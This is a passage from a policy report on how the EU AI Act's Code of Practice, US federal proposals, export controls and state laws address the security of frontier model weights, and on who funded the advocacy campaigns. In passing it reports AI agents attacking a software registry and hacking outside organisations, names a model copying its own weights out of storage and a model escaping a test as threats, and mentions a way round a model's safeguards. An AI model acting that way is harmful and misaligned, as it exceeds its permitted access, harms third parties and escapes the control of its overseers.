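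The Code seems a good compromise between a checklist and a vague standard. It lets developers adapt the measures to their own systems, while the AI Office can compare each substitute with a named measure. The Office needs officials who can tell an equivalent measure from a cheaper, weaker one.

The developer gives this justification in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the developer puts the model on the market. The report states the Security Goal, describes all the security measures and explains how they meet the goal. The developer must also say how far its measures align with international standards or other guidance, and Samwald and colleagues name RAND's 2024 study as an example. If outsiders have reviewed the developer's security, the developer includes their reports as far as confidentiality allows.

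The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except for any that national security laws require. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no right to an unredacted report. Developers must normally update the report for their most capable models every six months. They have to publish only a summary without the sensitive details, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

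If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can let the company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company has to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, but it does not yet have to describe all its security measures. A new model could therefore be on sale for about three weeks before officials know exactly how the developer protects it.

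Collecting these reports creates a security risk, because a spy who broke into the AI Office could learn how several leading developers guard their weights. The Code allows the Office to specify a secure channel for delivering the reports, but their safety after delivery depends on the Commission's defences.

### How the reference to SL3 disappeared

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), an expert proposal from four months before the final version, would have committed signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", a level on RAND's security scale. The final July text sets no required security level.

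| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | SL3 or equivalent | A Security Goal that covers insiders and professional groups with up to €1 million |
| Stronger attackers | Commits developers to higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as the detailed measures specify | Any other attackers the developer expects |
| Quality of the measures | State of the art | Appropriate |
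| What developers must protect | Unreleased weights, and research insights, training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Role of RAND's study | Defines the minimum | One example of guidance to compare measures with |

The change in the minimum is smaller than it looks, because the final Code does not mention SL3 but requires developers to prepare for almost exactly the attackers that SL3 should stop. A signatory that defended its weights only against amateurs would still break its commitment.

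The removal of all references to SL4 and SL5 matters more. The draft said developers would have to go beyond SL3, and it named the next levels. Under the final Code, a developer has to reach that conclusion itself when it lists the attackers it expects. The experts also softened "state-of-the-art" to "appropriate", although a recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

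The final Code also largely leaves out research know-how. The draft covered "algorithmic insights", methods that could help a rival train a comparable model. Appendix 4 concentrates on the weights. Its general measures would also make other files harder to steal, but a developer could meet every objective without controlling who hears about a new training method.

Neither text identifies who asked for the SL3 minimum or for its removal. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) counted around 1,000 stakeholders in the process, including developers, researchers, civil society groups and governments, who sent in 336 responses to the second draft alone. Developers had an obvious reason to prefer a standard they could define themselves. The experts may also have been reluctant to tie European rules to a study by an American research organisation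 that had not intended its levels as a compliance regime.

HackerOne, one of the participants, says in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it pressed for attack exercises, procedures for disclosing flaws and rewards for people who find them, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne sells such services. Its account is plausible, since Appendix 4 includes all three measures, but it doesn't show that the experts would have left them out without the company's pressure. For the SL3 minimum, there isn't even this much evidence, so a donor has no good basis for crediting it to a particular advocacy group.

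### Five days to report a theft

Under the EU Code, a signatory must tell the AI Office about a theft of weights within five days of learning of the breach or reasonably suspecting it, even if the theft has hurt nobody. None of the three American state laws requires a company to report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody.

The Code classes the theft of weights, or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, as a "serious cybersecurity breach". A company's first report on such a breach must give the dates, the chain of events, any resulting harm and the company's response. The company must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Other incidents have different deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious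 damage to property.

A developer might still contest the duty to report stolen weights. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of weights that nobody has used doesn't clearly fit any of these, and the Code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority if the two conflict. But the signatories accepted a text that lists the theft of weights, and a five-day deadline for reporting it would make little sense if it never had to be reported. The AI Office probably has the better argument, but no court has decided the point.

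A company that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55. The Code's five-day deadline doesn't apply to it, and because it never accepted the Code's list, it could more easily argue that a theft that caused no harm isn't a serious incident.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the wording of a reporting duty can matter. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, while California decided that it did not meet SB 53's threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

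OpenAI has not reported every incident involving its agents. In September, independent researchers revealed that the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also didn't report an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

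Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, and notes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. These cases concern what models did to others, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would report a theft of its own weights. But they show that the AI Office, like the American states, may depend on outsiders to learn what a developer has not reported.

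### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a developer to reduce risks. In an extreme case, it can order the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

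A company that stored its weights carelessly could face such a fine before anyone stole them, because Article 55 requires protection whether or not harm has occurred. The Commission itself imposes the fines, so enforcement doesn't depend on 27 national regulators. Relying on national regulators has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

These powers are better suited to testing models than to inspecting security. In an evaluation, officials or their appointed experts can examine a model and even its source code, but this won't show them who can enter a server room or whether a former contractor still has a working password. For such questions, the AI Office has to rely mainly on what the developer writes and on company insiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure whistleblower tool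 that insiders can use to report possible violations.

Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It is unclear how many of these people know how to stop spies from stealing data.

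A wider delay to the AI Act did not change the dates for Article 55, including the start of enforcement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Those rules were due in August 2026, and the main ones now apply from December 2027.

### The first requests for information

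The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models and asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The security of weights was one of the main subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, and whether they protect their physical infrastructure well. Virkkunen did not name the companies in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. A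 company that ignores such a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

Officials spoke more sharply after further reports about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had requested information from both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how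 many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security in response.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. The answer could matter a great deal for theft, because a developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and a copy stolen during that time would give the thief the longest lead. Signatories have promised to protect their models throughout development. But the act applies to companies that place models on the European market, and a developer might argue that Article 55 does not cover a model it has not yet released there. If that argument succeeded, the EU could enforce the duty only after the most dangerous period had passed.

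Advocacy groups are now concentrating on enforcement. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify this information. Their examples were computing power and test results, but the objection applies at least as strongly to security.

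By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or ordered one to improve its security. It still prefers a "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials and a company discuss problems before the AI Office uses its formal powers. These talks may persuade a developer to tighten access to its weights, but they are confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether they did.

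## US federal proposals and the voluntary review of new models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Article 55. As of early December 2026, no act of Congress specifically requires frontier developers as a group to protect their model weights. President Donald Trump's administration reviews new models before release under an arrangement that it calls voluntary and has not published. In June 2026 it also briefly used export controls against Anthropic. Members of Congress have proposed many stronger measures, and a defence act lets the Pentagon impose security requirements through its contracts.

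### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order makes it government policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but does not require the companies that own the property to guard it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as an asset and as a new means of attack. Much of the order directs agencies to defend government systems and critical infrastructure against hackers who use AI.

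Section 3 sets up the review of new models. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

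The order lists cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access. This seems to require officials to protect a model while they have it, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't cover the developer's own servers.

Industry had some influence on the final order. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the June text as narrower than the one he had planned to sign. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that good companies would cooperate but that "there are bad actors out there" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's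 *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

### An unpublished framework

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the administration had finished the review framework in early August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went through it with White House officials. Gao (高, 2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the framework covers only closed models and that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details. The administration had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

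No public information indicates that the review examines how a company protects its weights. The order called for a test of a model's capabilities, not its security. Officials may well ask about security in private, since a model dangerous enough to delay is also worth stealing, but outsiders can't know what they ask or which answers they accept.

Some observers think the voluntary label is misleading. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In August the advocacy group ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Gao cites the example of OpenAI, which in late June limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told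 Gao that a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

Section 3(c) formally rules out a licence, and a company could decline the review and release its model, but few would want to risk it after what happened to Anthropic in June. If officials can hold up a release, they could also insist on better security first, without any new law. Such a demand would still be weaker than a statute, because the public could not read it, a court would have little to review, and the next administration could drop it. Five Democratic senators raised part of this problem before the August meeting, when they asked the White House for its criteria and called for clear rules instead of shifting instructions.

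### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad without a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The requirement also applied to foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States.

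Anthropic could not restrict access by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether.

By Mills' account, officials imposed the controls because of a reported way to get past the models' safeguards, not because of theft. Getting past them might have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Export licensing is also a poor defence against theft, because spies would take the weights without seeking a licence. It might improve security indirectly, since a company that must keep foreign employees away from its weights first has to find out exactly who can access them. But nationality is a crude test of who poses a risk, because a rival could also bribe an American engineer.

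The Commerce Department started the episode, which lasted 18 days, and the advocacy groups played no visible part in it. It probably did more than the June order to persuade developers that they should cooperate with the review.

### Promises with deadlines

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the government would stick to self-regulation. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work the next month and told developers to report models that misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

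The commitment had no dates until December, when the White House published its terms. Each company is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

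The auditors should therefore arrive a year before Illinois requires any. It is unclear whether they will examine the protection of model weights, because the published terms refer to "model safety" and "technical safety controls". A company that breaks its commitments faces no federal penalty. The state laws could partly make up for this, because a developer that writes its new controls into the frontier AI framework it publishes in California has to follow them until it changes the document.

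### What members of Congress have proposed

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, June 2025 | Gottheimer, LaHood, Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi | Have the NSA write a guide to defending AI against foreign adversaries | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Require a plan that covers the security of nonpublic weights | Licensed private verifiers, twice a year |
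| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Require developers to report any theft of weights | Licensed private verifiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu, Moran | Require incident reports and the ability to shut models down | Department of Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act, September 2026 | Gottheimer, Lawler | Give the NSA full access to models before release | NSA |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November 2026 | None named | Set safeguards for each level of hazard | Federal examiners inside the companies |
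| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Let the government set safety standards and block releases | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before release | Independent verifiers |

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) goes further on stolen weights than any of the state laws. It counts unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of incident require no harm. Developers would have to report all four kinds to the Commerce Department, whereas the state laws exempt thefts that have injured nobody.

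The penalty would be larger too. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a company that hid a theft for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, who would see unredacted material and judge whether a developer's precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A weak plan that would pass an Illinois audit might therefore fail this review, although only "very large" developers would need a verifier.

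The earlier Great American AI Act also went beyond checking whether developers kept their promises. Roll Call reported that verifiers under the act would have assessed whether a developer's framework was adequate. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, would have audited the measures protecting model weights.

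As Mills describes it, the American AI Security Act would have the NSA evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The main change from the June order is that developers could no longer decline. Despite the Act's name, access to a model would not give the NSA the job of inspecting the developer's defences, although it would be well placed to do so because few organisations know more about how states steal data.

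*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to what security campaigners would want. Agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Energy Department's laboratories would have six months to sort models into hazard levels and define safeguards for each level, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards protect each model "from theft and misuse".

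That would have examiners the company doesn't choose inspect it against a standard it doesn't write. None of the three state laws includes either. RAND's security levels could supply part of the standard. But the paper is a short outline rather than a bill, and it does not specify which agency would employ the examiners or how they could force a company to fix a weakness. The only penalties it proposes are for defence suppliers that conceal risks, ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. The government would also have to compete with the companies to hire examiners.

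### Who wanted which measures

The proposals that focused most on theft by foreign states came from members of Congress who work on intelligence and China. The sponsors of the 2025 bill for an NSA guide included the leaders of the House subcommittee that oversees the agency and of the House committee on China (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025)). A matching Senate bill aimed to protect AI from "theft or sabotage by foreign actors" (Office of Sen. Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). A think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants the NSA to also offer to detect threats at the sites that hold frontier weights (IAPS's *After Mythos*). Both the guide and the threat detection would be voluntary for companies.

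In September 2026 ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. They asked mainly for compulsory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. The groups said less about theft. Their letter refers to companies' commitments "to security and safety" but does not mention model weights. Even if Congress granted every request, the standards might still concentrate on testing.

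OpenAI wanted a federal system modelled on the state laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI. According to Gao, Google proposed a federally supervised, industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Anthropic supported mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models.

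Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. If theft could foreseeably lead to catastrophe, such a duty could cover security the way SB 1047 would have, and courts would face the same difficulty in deciding what is reasonable.

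### Security as a condition of sale

The government can also require security as a customer. It can refuse to buy from companies that won't agree by contract to protections Congress has never imposed on the industry.

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the defence secretary to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI that the department acquires. The standards must cover insider threats, tampering and theft, among other risks, and build on the department's existing scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. The act does not itself set a level of protection, so suppliers' obligations depend on the standards the department writes and puts into its contracts.

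A supplier that broke such a condition could lose the contract. If it had falsely certified its security, it could also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Breaking a purchasing rule could therefore cost a supplier more than breaking the state laws.

A Pentagon contract may protect only the copy of a model that the government uses. If a developer installs a model on an isolated military network that meets the department's standard but keeps the same weights on its ordinary company servers, a spy could steal the second copy. The contract would have to cover every copy the developer holds, and some companies might then prefer not to sell. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing in commercial AI quickly at nearly $200 million, which is modest next to the revenue of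 the largest developers. The department can probably secure its own systems more easily than it can change how a whole company works.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the US, only state laws currently require frontier developers specifically to publish and follow a plan for protecting their model weights. A federal law that replaced these laws and ignored security would leave developers with fewer security duties than they have now.

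In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It created a task force to challenge them in court and, as Mills notes, threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose rules conflict with federal aims. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

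The constitutional argument rests on the commerce clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. A developer keeps one set of weights for customers across the country, so it can't meet California's security standard for Californians alone. On this argument, a California security rule therefore governs the whole industry, and regulating the whole industry should be left to Congress.

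But many valid state laws affect business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms were in other states. The three AI laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to show that the burden clearly outweighs the local benefit. That would be hard to show for the current security clauses, which are weak and let each company write its own plan. The task force would have a better case against a state that required SL4, or against several states with incompatible standards.

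Congress could settle the matter by statute. In March 2026 the White House proposed a legislative framework that Rep. Josh Gottheimer said "broadly blocks state AI laws" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026)). ArcaMax reported that the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The Senate negotiators' plan would also override state laws. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state ones, but Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong.

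The advocacy groups do not oppose all preemption. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would keep full state authority until Congress has put a "truly strong" framework into effect. After that, states would stay free to legislate outside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which implies that federal rules could override state laws in those three areas. ARI's position makes sense for the security of weights, since a single demanding standard would do more than three laws that let developers set their own standards. The risk is deciding too early that the federal framework is strong enough.

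The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January, which made broad preemption less likely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act in early December and found that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles AI and so its likely next chair, has set out a framework aimed at catastrophic risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

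Passing a strong federal law will still be difficult. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again, most need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. They consider it the strongest, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, developers would not have to comply with most of it until about the end of 2028.

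## Who paid for the campaigns and who paid to oppose them

Much of the traceable money behind these campaigns came from Open Philanthropy, the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropies of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Their known grants to the groups that sponsored the California bills totaled at most a few million dollars a year. Technology companies and their executives spent far more on AI politics, some to support regulation and some to oppose it. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for regulation.

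### The donors and the groups they funded

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures. It was an early backer of the Center for AI Safety, the research charity whose Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records $4.03 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes.

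Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant" of $1.87 million in October 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as about one year of operating support. Open Philanthropy was therefore already withdrawing when Wiener introduced SB 1047 four months later, although its money probably lasted for most of the time the bill was under consideration.

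The Action Fund is a separate organisation, formed in July 2023 to lobby. Its revenue that year was $719,000, according to Cause IQ. In 2024 it had revenue of $3.6 million and spent $2.4 million, according to Siviq. Both sites compile nonprofits' tax filings.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of the Action Fund's main donors. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of evaluators recommend grants for him to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1.62 million for the Action Fund. If all of it arrived in 2024, it made up about 45% of the Action Fund's revenue that year.

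Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in 2020. She said in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies were its main funder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The chief executive of Omidyar Network later endorsed SB 53 in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. Tallinn's support for Encode grew tenfold between 2024 and 2025, the year SB 53 passed.

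The Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 and helped shape the Illinois law, does not disclose its donors. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows $520,000 for the project from Jaan Tallinn. Nick Beckstead, who leads the project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

Economic Security California Action, the other sponsor of both California bills, is not on either of Tallinn's lists. It became involved in SB 1047 because of a different interest, the public computing cluster CalCompute.

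| Group | 2022–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $11.1 million (Open Philanthropy, general support) | $1.1 million (Tallinn) | $434,000 (Tallinn) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $719,000 (all donors) | $3.6 million (all donors) | $772,000 (Tallinn) |
| Encode | Omidyar's philanthropies, amount not stated | $50,000 (Tallinn) | $516,000 (Tallinn) |
| Secure AI Project | — | — | $520,000 (Tallinn) |
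| RAND, technology and security work | $16 million (Open Philanthropy) | $2.5 million (Open Philanthropy) | $2.5 million (Open Philanthropy), $1 million (Tallinn) |
| SaferAI | — | $95,000 (Tallinn) | $311,000 (Tallinn) |
| The Future Society | — | $97,000 (Tallinn) | $336,000 (Tallinn) |
| Pour Demain | — | $70,000 (Tallinn) | — |
| CeSIA | — | $48,000 (Tallinn) | — |

These figures are minimums because most of the groups have other donors. Tallinn's sums are recommendations, and a few may never have become grants. SaferAI's 2025 money includes $111,000 that depended on it raising the same amount elsewhere.

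The last four groups work on European AI policy. Tallinn gave them a total of $310,000 in 2024, the year experts began drafting the EU Code. All four grants were for general support, so the groups could choose how to spend the money.

### What American charities may spend on lobbying

The Center for AI Safety needed a second organisation because of American tax law. Donors to a section 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts, but the charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work or support or oppose candidates.

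Charities can choose to have their lobbying limited by a formula instead of the vague word "substantial". The formula allows them to spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year could spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that amount going to urging the public to contact legislators.

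A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), such as the Action Fund, may lobby without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. For a donor who pays income tax at 37% and can deduct the whole of a charitable gift, giving $1 million to the Center would cost $630,000 after tax, while giving it to the Action Fund would cost the full $1 million.

Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a stricter rule and owe a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying. They may still give general support to a charity that lobbies within its limit, which is one reason so many grants in this field are labeled "general support."

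Only attempts to influence particular legislation count against a charity's lobbying allowance, so research and comments to a regulator about its rules are exempt. A charity could freely urge New York's DIGIT office to demand fuller security plans from developers, but asking legislators to vote for Gounardes's audit bill would use up part of the allowance.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND four grants for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion: $5.5 million in April 2023, $10.5 million that October, $2.5 million in April 2024 and $2.5 million in May 2025. It gave a further $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, more than three quarters of all the grants they record for RAND between 2020 and 2024.

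Much of this money paid for other things, including a graduate school and research on China. But donations also paid for the 2024 study that defined the five security levels. Donors could fund that research without a lobbying allowance or a legislator's vote. Within a year, a draft of the EU Code proposed one of those levels, SL3, as a legal minimum. The final Code kept a similar minimum without naming SL3.

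### Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee

In early 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project tried to take the California model to three Republican-controlled states. Advocates had been preparing model bills for the new sessions, according to Pluribus News' *Outside groups prep AI regulation push amid tech, Trump opposition*. The bills in these states, like the one in Illinois, covered both catastrophic risk and child safety, Pluribus News reported in *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026).

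Within days of each other, the two groups hired the same law firm to lobby for them in Nebraska. Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced LB 1083 on 15 January. The Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083* says the bill would have required selected companies to disclose their tests and safeguards for preventing serious harm to children or the wider public. Between January and mid-March the groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state, not counting their own staff's time. The Washington Examiner called that a considerable sum for a state campaign.

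Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project testified for Nebraska's LB1083, as did the state attorney general's office, which liked that the bill left technical decisions to developers. The committee advanced it 7–0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

White House officials then pressed for changes, and legislators narrowed the bill to chatbots, as Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported. On 17 April the legislature ended the bill by postponing it indefinitely (LegiScan's *NE LB1083*). The same day, the legislature passed a chatbot safety law based on another senator's bill (LegiScan's *NE LB525*).

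In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, in January. Days later, Fiefia introduced HB 286, which would have required frontier companies to publish safety plans. Encode also commissioned a poll and used the results in mass text messages asking voters to press their representatives. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a survey found that 90% of voters supported requiring safety and security protocols. The question combined managing critical risks with protecting children, so the result is weak evidence of how much voters cared about stolen models.

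The opposition's decisive document was a one-sentence memo from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, dated 12 February. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo went to the Republican majority leader of the state senate, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). The bill failed to pass before the session closed on 6 March, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

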